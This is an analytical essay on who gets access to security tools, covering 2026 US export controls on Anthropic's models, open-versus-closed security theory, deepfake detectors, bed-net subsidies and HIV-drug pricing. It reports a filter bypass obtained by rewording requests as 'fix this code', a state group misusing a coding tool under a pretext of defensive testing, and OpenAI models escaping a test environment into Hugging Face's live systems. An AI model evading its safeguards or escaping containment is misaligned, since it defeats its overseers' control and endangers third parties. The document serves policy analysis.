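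Mayer Brown's legal briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long treated remote use of software as outside export law as long as no code or technology changed hands. A customer abroad who queries a model receives answers, while the model stays on the company's computers. The department based the new licence requirement on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for the military-intelligence concern in what these models can reportedly do, but says that requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world has no precedent. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

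Access returned in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Small group of approved partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Public again, with tighter filters | Approved US organisations, with talks about others |

The organisations approved on 26 June operate or defend critical infrastructure, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

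The episode is an unusually literal case of levelling down. For two weeks, foreign and American customers were equal because none of them had either model. The exemptions then created a gap by helping some Americans, though they took nothing further from anyone else. Someone who objects to inequality in itself would have to say that the exemptions made things worse in one respect. A defender abroad had more reason to complain about the order of 12 June than about the exemptions, because the order took away a tool they had been using three days earlier.

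### The case for the order

The security argument is that a tool for finding flaws also helps people exploit them, so keeping it from attackers can protect everyone, including people who may not use it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as presented by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. By his account, a trusted partner had shown that Fable's filters could fail in a way he compared to a working cyber weapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to repair the filters or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Officials also feared misuse by Chinese and Russian agencies. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos.

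Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Every model Anthropic later tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the research at Anthropic's request, reached a similar view. In her account, reported in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, Fable refused to review code for security problems but agreed to "fix this code", and the researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

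In an open letter, forty-two security executives and researchers made the broader point that attackers could use other models, so the order disarmed only defenders. Evidence from the following month complicates their argument. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, with leading closed models whose safeguards they had switched off. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Attackers who could only download a model therefore had a real but clearly weaker substitute.

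These results support restricting a version without strong filters, such as Mythos 5. They are much less relevant to Fable 5, where the question was how well the filters worked. The evidence suggests that Amazon's bypass gave attackers little help, but it does not rule out a worse one. Stimson, which opposes lasting restrictions, accepts that a temporary limit on Mythos may have been right.

The settlement also had a drawback for defenders. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests in ordinary programming more often. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable harder to use for defence.

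### States that depend on another state's models

In August, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argued in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that access to the best AI models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the June order proved another government can revoke that access in days. They divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, meaning everyone else. The two producers control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI.

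Attackers do not face the same restriction. They can download open-weight models and train away the safeguards, or open ordinary commercial accounts under false pretences. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used an Anthropic coding tool against about 30 organisations by pretending to do defensive testing. A dependent state could therefore lose its best defensive tools while its attackers keep tools that are nearly as good. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such a state to a trailing-edge organisation.

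In terms of the table of households, the people of that state are less safe than before, but the holders' defences did not cause this. Attackers became stronger, and an export decision took away some of the state's means of defending against them. The state would be better off if it regained access to the models or if attackers lost their access. Taking the models away from the approved American organisations would not help it.

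The immediate danger is smaller than the argument may suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as old software and default passwords, and they call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate". They describe businesses that had to stop work when the models were withdrawn, but cite no attack that succeeded as a result. Defenders can often sort security logs, review code and decide which repairs are most urgent without the best model.

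Dependence also gives the producer bargaining power. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology. This is close to the bargain at Buterin's castle. But using this power often can weaken it. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo. *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026) described panic in Europe and delight among China's open-source developers after the June order.

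Few countries can build their own leading AI models the way Europe built Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and could reach one to three billion dollars by late 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A country that rents foreign chips or cloud services still depends on foreign suppliers, but at a different point in the supply chain.

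Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states secure the ability to run models instead of trying to train the best ones. A country could keep copies of open-weight models on its own computers for government and critical services, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would also need enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3's developer, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised processors. Important organisations should have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and should regularly practise switching to the local model. Defenders who suddenly lost access to a supplier's model would then still have tools, though weaker ones. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a country with little money would almost certainly gain more protection today from basic security than from training a model.

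Some critics think the problem will pass. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and American controls on encryption did fail in the 1990s because anyone could copy the software. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that such controls fail slowly, and a country without the best tools can suffer real harm in the meantime. They respond to the objection that June was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse a measure once it has worked. OpenAI had also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners that month at the government's request. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge, however, that they are generalising from a single episode.

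Their proposals would let producer states keep their controls but make them more predictable. Governments would publish the grounds for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, and keep access open for allied security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure even when they withdraw it from the public. This would answer much of the security case for restriction, because attackers would still be excluded. Governments would also have to say in advance who counts as a defender. The Trump administration had still not published its framework for frontier models by mid-October. Conner (2026) noted then, in *The Many Open Questions*, that it was unclear whether the framework would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

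## Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to keep copies of open-weight models because no foreign government can take those copies back. But attackers can download the same files. Publishing anything about a defence can help both defenders and attackers, and which side gains more depends partly on what the publisher releases.

### What can be open

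The makers of a filter that catches fraudulent emails could publish its design, which describes how it works, or its source code, which programmers can run and change. If the filter learned from examples, they could release those examples or the weights, the numbers that training produced, which let anyone run the finished filter. They could also publish a flaw, such as the filter ignoring text inside pictures. The training examples might help a rival build a better filter over several months, while news of the flaw would help fraudsters the same day.

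Developers of open-weight AI models often keep their training data private. Users can run and alter such a model, but nobody can read its billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, so the model is harder to check for hidden behaviour than source code is.

### Buterin's argument for open source

In *I support it only if it's open source*, Buterin proposes openness as a response to the fear that new technology will mainly strengthen the powerful, though he would himself accept most technologies even if they were closed. He argues that when a design is open, people in any country can use it and pay only for making each copy. They can also become producers, gaining skills and income that handouts do not bring. Outsiders can check whether a product does what its maker claims. And if the maker goes bankrupt or switches off a feature remotely, owners can get the product repaired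 elsewhere.

The obvious alternative to openness is to let gatekeepers decide who may use a dangerous technology, but Buterin doubts that trustworthy ones exist. His main example is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret germ-weapons programme. He adds that a national government may have reasons to share access fairly among its own citizens, but no powerful body has the job of ensuring fairness between countries. The American export order of June 2026, issued ten months after his essay, supports this last point.

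Buterin allows exceptions. He opposes weapons, superintelligent AI and gain-of-function research, which makes germs more dangerous to study them. Giving everyone nuclear weapons would end nuclear inequality, he writes, but would almost certainly kill billions. If a technology seems safe only behind closed doors, he suggests that it may be better not to develop it and to invest in something less risky. He also accepts limits on how open research is used. He would want researchers to publish their work on altering the climate, while laws and treaties limited who could carry it out, since large interventions are easy to detect.

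Most of this argument is about power and access. Only the point about checking is relevant to whether an open defence stops more attacks than a closed one, but attackers can read the published material too.

### From Kerckhoffs to a hidden pit

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, wrote that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy captures it, so only the key should need to be secret. An army can change a key overnight, but replacing a whole system takes far longer. If designers follow this principle and assume that the enemy knows the design, publishing a good design should do little harm. The principle does not show that publishing helps, though, and Kerckhoffs did not say that armies should publish their ciphers.

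In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) tried to explain why soldiers, who still hide their minefields, disagree with programmers about secrecy. His example is a pit covered with leaves. It works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or sees it will walk round it next time and can tell others where it is. Hiding a defence is therefore most useful when attackers get only one try, learn little from failure, or cannot share what they learn.

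Software sold in millions of copies meets none of these conditions. Swire imagines a program with twelve routes to a forbidden function, eleven of which freeze the program for good. An attacker with a single copy has a one in twelve chance of picking the right route. An attacker who can freely buy or copy the program will find the right route after six or seven attempts on average, and can then post it online for everyone else. Burglars, by contrast, can pass a hidden camera repeatedly without learning where it is.

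Swire's later article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side. This table illustrates his four types with simple examples.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: a city street map | Open source: a well-designed cipher |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the position of mines | Information sharing: a warning about an unrepaired flaw |

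Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a defence has many users and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order them all to make repairs. An army knows who its soldiers are and can command them, so it gains little from public disclosure. A software maker whose customers include thousands of dental practices has neither advantage, so it gains more.

The hard cases are in the bottom right of the table, where both sides gain, as when a published patch exposes those who have not installed it. An article from the London School of Economics reports a study comparing attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed only to a limited group. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread further and end sooner, but the total number was about the same. The researchers infer that disclosure speeds up countermeasures as well as attacks. Even with a similar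 total, more of the harm could fall on organisations that are slow to respond.

### Anderson's result

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson proved in 2002 that, under certain assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. His result would lead us to expect a rough balance of this kind.

His proof starts from how testers find flaws. If testing triggers flaw *i* at a rate E*ᵢ*, the chance that it remains undiscovered after *t* hours is e^(−E*ᵢt*). Testers find the easy flaws first, and the rare ones remain. In a large program, the rate at which testers find new flaws then falls roughly as K/*t*, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. If K is 1, then after 10,000 hours of testing, they will find new flaws at a rate of about one per 10,000 hours.

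Now suppose that flaws are five times harder to find without the source code. The defenders' 10,000 hours find only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would with the code, so more flaws remain, and someone with the code would find one every 2,000 hours. But the attackers don't have the code either, so they work five times more slowly and again need 10,000 hours to find a flaw. Secrecy slows both searches by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

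A software company's staff can read closed code while attackers cannot, but Anderson argues that this gives the company little advantage because outside testers usually do far more of the work. Suppose staff spend 20,000 hours testing the code and outsiders spend 2 million. If the code is open, testing totals 2.02 million hours, and an attacker needs about that long to find a flaw. If it is closed, outsiders and attackers both work five times more slowly. The outsiders' testing then counts for only 400,000 hours, the total falls to 420,000, and an attacker needs five times that, or 2.1 million hours, which is 4 per cent more than with open code.

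AI could strengthen the company's objection. If AI agents did the equivalent of 2 million hours of searching for flaws inside the company, an attacker would need 12 million hours against the closed program and 4 million against the open one. The closed program's advantage would shrink again if AI also became good at analysing programs without their source code. If flaws were only 1.2 times harder to find that way, the attacker would need 4.4 million hours against the closed program and 4 million against the open one.

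The theorem assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that testers find them at random, and that makers repair them as soon as they are found. Anderson meant it to draw attention to these assumptions. He thought real systems would often violate them, and that these violations would determine whether attackers or defenders benefit.

Slow repair favours attackers. Customers delay updates for fear of breaking something, and IBM once repaired flaws in its mainframe software only around the eighth time users reported them. Open development can add another delay, because programmers may put a repair in the public code before users receive it. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment in which the model GLM 5.3 turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

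Vendors often have an incentive to delay fixing flaws. Anderson describes companies that kept quiet about flaws until television coverage forced them to act, and one that spent its whole notice period arguing over which department was to blame. The prospect of publication gives such companies a reason to act sooner. Open projects may also attract more careful programmers and users who are more willing to report problems. Anderson makes a rough comparison between Windows and Linux in the early 2000s, when each had about fifty reported flaws a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it, so on his model it should have been far more reliable. He infers that better code or better testing made up the difference for Linux, though reported flaws are a crude measure of security.

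Secrecy can fail suddenly when a system's flaws are related, because finding one helps people find others. For about 20 years few people outside the payments industry studied the devices that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology soon offered little protection.

Attackers also have a structural advantage when a program contains many rare flaws. Anderson imagines a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will repair about 1,000, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only one in a thousand. Opening the code would speed up both searches but would not remove the attacker's advantage.

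For ordinary software, then, theory gives no general reason to expect openness to make a defence much stronger or much weaker. This supports Buterin's case more than it may seem to, because if security is roughly equal either way, wider access and freedom from a single supplier can be reason enough to choose openness.

### Detectors that forgers can practise on

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording that AI has produced or altered, often to make someone appear to say or do something they did not. Detectors look for traces of this process, such as odd facial lines or unnatural patterns in the sound. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, point out that a detector becomes easier to evade as it becomes easier to obtain.

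Forgers can easily evade a published detector because some AI generators are already trained to fool a detector. The generator makes a fake, a second program assesses it, and training adjusts the generator to make its next fake look more genuine. A forger can use a published detector as that second program. Kerckhoffs's remedy of a secret key does not help here, because the defence consists of knowing which traces to look for. Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish five levels of exposure.

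| What outsiders can get | What a forger can do |
|---|---|
| The trained detector | Train a generator until its fakes pass |
| Unlimited tests on the owner's computers | Keep altering a fake until one version passes |
| The design but not the weights | Rebuild the detector, given data, skill and computing power |
| A limited number of tests, for approved users | Steal a password and try a few fakes |
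| Nothing, not even news that it exists | Use a new type of fake that the detector has not learned to spot |

Suppose a detector catches 99.9 per cent of altered versions of a fake. A forger with unlimited tests needs 1,000 attempts on average to get one through, and a computer can make that many quickly. With a stolen password that allows ten tests a day, the same search takes about 100 days on average, and the detector's owner may notice. Even without direct access, a forger learns something whenever a platform labels or removes a video. A detector whose owner acts at once is therefore like Swire's pit. Using a detector only to count fakes across a platform gives forgers no such feedback, which makes it more like his hidden camera.

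Keeping a poor detector secret does not make it accurate, however. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, one entry ranked first on videos Facebook had made, with about 83 per cent accuracy, but 905th on videos from real users, with about 57 per cent. The best entry on real users' videos was only about 65 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. If 1,000 of a million videos are fake and a detector correctly classifies 65 per cent of each kind, it flags 650 fakes and nearly 350,000 genuine videos.

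Leibowicz and colleagues recommend "goldilocks exposure", with neither too much sharing nor too little. A few trusted organisations would hold the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, for videos that could affect millions of lives. Civil-society groups would vet journalists, give them limited use of weaker versions, and refer the most serious cases to the trusted organisations. With too little sharing, research slows and most defenders never get the latest methods.

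A detector's effective coverage is the share of newsrooms that have it multiplied by the share of fakes it catches. Suppose that 5 per cent of newsrooms have a secret detector that catches 80 per cent of fakes, so that newsrooms as a whole catch 4 per cent. After publication, 60 per cent have it, but forgers adapt and it catches only 5 per cent, for a total of 3 per cent. Openness can therefore give more newsrooms a detector and still reduce the share of fakes caught overall. If vetted access instead reached 30 per cent of newsrooms and the detector still caught 60 per cent of fakes, the total would be 18 per cent. These figures are invented, and Leibowicz and colleagues based their advice on workshops with ten specialists, without a trial of the different arrangements.

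Buterin's exceptions concern technologies that people could use to hurt each other, so they do not cover a detector, which is harmless but can become useless once published. Leaving it undeveloped would help only the forgers. Someone has to decide who may use it, and these gatekeepers may neglect the people Buterin worries about. Leibowicz and colleagues warned that poorer countries could have little access if nobody paid to vet organisations there.

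### Who lacks a working detector

Five years later, that warning looks sound. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) describes a "detection equity gap" between what detectors can do in theory and what they do for journalists and fact-checkers in poorer countries. It was written for WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, and draws on interviews and on cases from March 2023 to April 2025.

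Price and lack of skill keep some people from using detection tools. Tools charge by the check or by subscription, and some free services start charging once people depend on them. One fact-checker could not use a voice-recognition tool because it required programming in Python. Even when a tool is free, it may not work well. Detectors are often trained mainly on clear videos of people speaking English or Spanish, so they struggle with compressed clips from messaging apps, darker skin and less common languages. In one case from Sudan, specialists had trouble verifying a recorded conversation because their tool could not process the local language.

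Free public deepfake detectors can mislead. Journalists in Mexico tested a genuine photograph and a deepfake on several of them and got contradictory results, and one detector wrongly classified the genuine photograph as manipulated. Specialists with better tools reached a firm and correct conclusion.

Anlen and Wojciak recommend that makers explain what a detector is for, which kinds of material it handles and where it fails, but withhold its source code and the exact patterns it looks for. Buterin asks makers for much more openness. Anlen and Wojciak's article also provides evidence for more openness, citing tests in which open-source detectors improved significantly after researchers retrained them on real-world deepfakes. A Sudanese university would need a detector's weights to adapt it to local speech, but if those weights leaked, a forger could use them too.

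WITNESS avoids part of this problem by sharing expertise instead of software. Since 2023 its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force has passed suspicious files from journalists to forensic specialists, who return an explanation but do not release the detector. WITNESS's *News and Events* announced a first regional version in Brazil for the October 2026 election. The arrangement reaches people without money or training, but it is limited by the number of files the specialists can examine.

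### Open-weight models as a defence

An open-weight model can remain useful to defenders even when attackers have it too. If a hospital uses one to find forgotten machines and repair old software, the repairs still work after an attacker downloads the same model. In this respect, open-weight models are more like Anderson's testers than like a deepfake detector.

Open models also have practical advantages for defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending confidential records abroad, and can keep using it whatever a foreign government orders. The Decoder reports that open models cost much less to run than closed ones. In July 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off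 the attack, which took considerable effort.

Anyone who can change a model can also change its safeguards. A company that runs a closed model can tighten its filters or close an abuser's account, but a developer cannot recall open weights that people have downloaded. Some open models have few safeguards to begin with. In an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the requests for help with cyberattacks or risky biology. Defenders can also benefit from a model that refuses less, because requests to examine code for weaknesses look much the same whoever makes them. Fable 5 refused some of these requests.

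How much this matters depends on what the models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests mentioned earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published it in July, shortly before the developer, Moonshot AI, released the model's weights. Besides the simulated company network, the testers used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and had the models try to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open model. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

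Kimi K3's one success on the network shows that an open model can attack a small, weakly defended company on its own once someone has given it a way in. But the simulation had no defenders responding to the intrusion. The closed models were also tested with their safeguards switched off, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer could get from them. An attacker who cannot get past the safeguards may find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

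Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test. UK AISI put the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months. The two organisations used different methods, so their estimates do not show that the gap widened over the summer. The gap seems shorter for general ability. In May, Epoch AI reported that, on its index of overall capability, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

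If open models trail the best closed models by six months, defenders with access to the closed models have some time to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model of similar strength. This is part of the case for selective access. But an organisation that takes eight months to install a repair gets no benefit from that lead. The lag also puts defenders who have only open models at a disadvantage against any attacker who obtains a closed model by theft or deception.

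### When the recipe is free and the kitchen is not

Openness lowers a price only by removing some of the costs behind it. Suppose a medicine costs £1 billion to develop and £5 a course to make, and 10 million people need one course each. A company with exclusive rights has to charge at least £105 a course to recover its money. If the formula is open, rival makers can sell it for little more than £5, but somebody else must have paid the £1 billion. Buterin recognises that requiring openness rules out many ways of making money. He believes that prices are often high because development costs keep competitors away, while each copy is cheap to make. Openness lowers the price far less when each copy is expensive to make.

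Large AI models are somewhere in between. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes, about the memory of 90 ordinary laptops, and running the model takes more. Few dental practices could run it themselves. They could rent it from a company that does, since TechInformed reports that the licence lets third parties run the model on their own equipment. The practice would again depend on a supplier, but it could switch to another that runs the same model. For some defences, a non-profit pays to run the service for everybody, as Let's Encrypt does for the certificates that secure websites need.

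The freedom to build a defence is even less useful to people who lack the resources to build one. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a researcher who publishes the design of a detector without its weights. Facebook and a hostile state's propaganda agency both have far more data than she had, and use it to build better versions. A small newspaper can read the same article but cannot build the detector. Similarly, a country that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it indefinitely but cannot train a successor. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the country's defenders would still have the 2026 model while attackers moved on to newer ones.

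## What a price does to coverage, and who can pay

Even when anyone may copy a design, somebody has to pay for materials, staff and upkeep. If a protection also helps people who do not own it, buyers who pay for it themselves tend to buy too little.

### Worth having, but nobody buys it

Suppose a protection costs 10, is worth 6 to the household that buys it, and is worth 8 in total to other people. Each purchase would bring benefits of 14 for a cost of 10. But each household counts only its own 6, so none of them buys. A town of 100 such households misses out on a gain of 400.

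If all 100 bought it and the benefits to others were spread evenly, every household would pay 10 and receive 14. But each would be 4 better off if it dropped out, whatever the others did. A subsidy of a little over 4 would persuade people to buy, but they would stop when it ended. The government would have to keep paying, whereas in the example of the two airlines it could stop once both were screening.

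How much people will pay also depends on how much cash they have. A mother might think a bed net is worth 12 but have only 3 with her when she visits the clinic.

The standard advice in economics is to set the subsidy equal to the benefit to others, here 8, which would cut the price to 2. *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) adjusts this rule for products that protect others only if the owner uses them. In its model, the best subsidy is the benefit to others multiplied by the share of the extra units that people use, so the case for giving a protection away depends partly on how much of it goes unused. If people use only half of the extra nets they take because of the subsidy, the best subsidy falls from 8 to 4.

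### Free and priced bed nets in Kenya

Cohen and Dupas measured this in 2007 at 20 clinics for pregnant women in western Kenya. They randomly assigned five clinics to give away treated bed nets, eleven to sell them at one of three prices, and four to offer none, for comparison. Even the highest price, 40 Kenyan shillings ($0.60), was about a tenth of what a net cost and less than pregnant women in the area normally paid. Some weeks later, interviewers made unannounced visits to a random sample of the women who had nets to see whether they had hung them.

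| Price of a net | Women who took one | Women who took one and were using it |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 99% | 65% |
| $0.15 | 92% | 46% |
| $0.30 | 82% | 45% |
| $0.60 | 39% | 15% |

Effective coverage was therefore more than four times as high with free nets as at $0.60. The usage figures for the two middle prices are imprecise, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance.

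Free nets were not wasted more often than nets that women had paid for. Of the 226 owners interviewers reached, 62 per cent said they were using the net, and use neither rose nor fell steadily with the price. Many of the others were waiting for the baby to be born or for an old net to wear out. More than 90 per cent still had their nets, and no second-hand market appeared. But so few women bought nets at $0.60 that the trial could have missed a moderate difference in use.

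The trial also tested whether paying for a net makes people value it more. On some days, women who had already put their money on the counter drew an envelope that might give them a discount or a free net. They had all been willing to pay the full price, so any later difference in use would come from what they had paid. Cohen and Dupas found no difference, though again the sample was small.

The price also did not direct nets to the women who needed them most. Anaemia is a common sign of malaria in pregnancy, but women who bought nets at $0.60 were no more anaemic than women at the comparison clinics. The buyers were more likely to be able to read and seemed somewhat better off.

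Cohen and Dupas then estimated how many children's lives each price would save, under nine sets of assumptions about how well nets protect their users and neighbours. Free nets saved the most lives under all nine, and under five they also cost less per life saved than nets sold at $0.60. Under the middle assumptions, free nets saved 27 lives for every 1,000 women, at $284 per life, and nets at $0.60 saved 8, at $339 per life. The total cost for every 1,000 women was about $7,700 for free nets and $2,700 for nets at $0.60, so a health ministry with a fixed budget could supply free nets to far fewer clinics.

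### The case for charging

Supporters of fees argue that they bring in money, keep suppliers in business, and stop people from taking things they will not use. The Kenyan results suggest that fees bring in little money. Of 1,000 women offered a $7 net for $0.60, about 390 would buy, and their $234 would cover less than a tenth of the cost of their nets. A fee can even raise the cost per person. J-PAL's *The impact of price on take-up and use of preventive health products*, a 2018 review by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes a Kenyan programme that gave children deworming tablets. When the programme began charging an average of $0.30 a child, the share of children treated fell from 75 to 18 per cent. Its fixed costs were then spread over fewer children, and the cost per child treated rose from $1.48 to $4.26.

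Upkeep is a more serious concern. Nets wear out, and families who got the first one free might refuse to pay for the next. Dupas (2013), in *Subsidies for Health Products*, reports a trial that offered Kenyan households a first net at a random price between zero and $3.80 and, a year later, offered all of them another for $2.30. Those who had received a large subsidy were more willing to pay, apparently because they had learned that nets work. Dupas's *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products* (2014) confirms the learning effect and finds no sign that people had come to regard the low price as normal. Learning would not have replaced the subsidy, though, because only 33 per cent of households bought a first net at $1.50 and 6 per cent at $3.50. The trials mostly concerned nets, tablets and chlorine, which need no repairs, so they are weak evidence about defences that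 need weekly maintenance, such as a computer network's monitoring system.

The argument about waste has some support. In Zambia, researchers found that higher prices screened out some households that would not have used chlorine to purify their water. Dupas also describes a study in which prices helped direct malaria medicine to people who had malaria, since sick people will pay more readily than healthy ones. This matters because people who take the medicine without having malaria may delay the right treatment and encourage resistant parasites.

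Requiring a small effort was better than charging a small price at limiting chlorine to households that would use it. J-PAL's *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya* describes a trial with 1,118 parents of young children. Some could buy chlorine at half price, some received it free, and some received monthly vouchers for a free bottle at a local shop or clinic. At a visit several months later, 12 per cent of the households that had to pay had chlorine in their water, compared with 34 per cent of those that got it free. Vouchers did as well as free delivery, although parents redeemed only 40 per cent of them. The voucher system screened out 88 per cent of the households that would have accepted free chlorine and not used it. Poorer families were more likely to redeem vouchers, while richer families were more likely to buy chlorine.

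Many people who turn down a cheap protection evidently want it, and time or credit can help them buy it. When Kenyan families had three months to use a discount voucher, 73 per cent bought a net at $0.60, compared with 39 per cent of women who had to pay on the spot, although the two trials studied different groups. In India, 52 per cent of households bought at least one full-priced net when they could borrow the money.

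In a newer summary of 17 studies, J-PAL recommends giving away products that every household needs and offering free vouchers for those that only some need. It acknowledges that governments, aid agencies or charities would have to fund free distribution. The trials are good evidence for a price of zero, but they don't show who should pay.

### A drug at $28,218 and at $40

A net costs a few dollars to make and little to invent, whereas new drugs are expensive to develop but often cheap to produce, so their price can vary enormously between buyers. Lenacapavir, an injection that protects almost completely against HIV for six months, has a list price of $28,218 a year in the United States. *Approval of a cheap version of HIV-prevention shot lenacapavir raises hopes* (Ungar, 2026) reports that a generic version should cost $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries, about a seven-hundredth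 of the US price.

The $40 is a rough guide to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more person. The developer, Gilead Sciences, also had to pay for research and trials, which are fixed costs that don't depend on how many people use the drug. The rest of the American price doesn't measure those fixed costs, because it includes profit and reflects what insurers will pay. Even the $40 price depended on outside help. *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the health agency Unitaid and two partners gave the Indian manufacturer, Dr. Reddy's, financial and technical support.

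Gilead licensed lenacapavir to six generic manufacturers in October 2024 and charges them no royalties. Dr. Reddy's version was the first to gain American approval, which its backers announced on 2 November 2026. On 25 November, the Global Fund announced in *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) that the first doses had reached Zambia. It expected a delivery to Uganda within days and one to Zimbabwe in early 2027. Generics for HIV prevention have often taken about a decade to follow the original, but this one took 16 months from Gilead's approval.

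When the generic won approval, a little over 125,000 people in Africa had started on Gilead's version of the drug. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, another of the backers, estimates that 20 million people worldwide need preventive HIV medicine. Supplying them all for a year would cost $800 million at $40 each, or $564 billion at the American list price, not counting staff or the HIV test that each person needs before every injection.

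Clinics could have cheap generic lenacapavir injections in 2027 but lack the tablets needed to start new patients on them. New patients take four tablets over the first two days so that the drug reaches a protective level quickly. Make Medicines Affordable's *Lenacapavir* (2026), from a campaign for cheaper medicines, warns that generic manufacturers see little profit in tablets that each patient needs only once. One manufacturer does not plan to make them, and another is months away from applying for approval.

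Gilead's licences for the HIV drug lenacapavir leave out many middle-income countries. *A pathway is not access* (Make Medicines Affordable, 2026) names 14 in Latin America, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru. The last three took part in the drug's trials. *Lenacapavir, the revolutionary HIV drug, still hasn’t reached Latin America* (Royo Gual, 2026) describes protesters at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in July with signs reading "Tested in Brazil, denied to Brazilians". Talks between Brazil and the company had produced no deal by then (Collucci, 2026, *Brasil assina dois acordos com farmacêuticas*). In September Gilead (2026) announced a partnership with the Pan American Health Organization to speed up access in the region. Campaigners asked for the partnership's terms, and in early November Prange de Oliveira (2026), in *HIV-Prophylaxe in Brasilien*, was still accusing the company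 of blocking access for hundreds of thousands of Brazilians.

The people left out are no worse off than before the drug existed, but they go without it even though they, or their governments, could probably pay more than it costs to make. Others lose too, because preventing one person's infection also protects that person's future partners.

### The security poverty line

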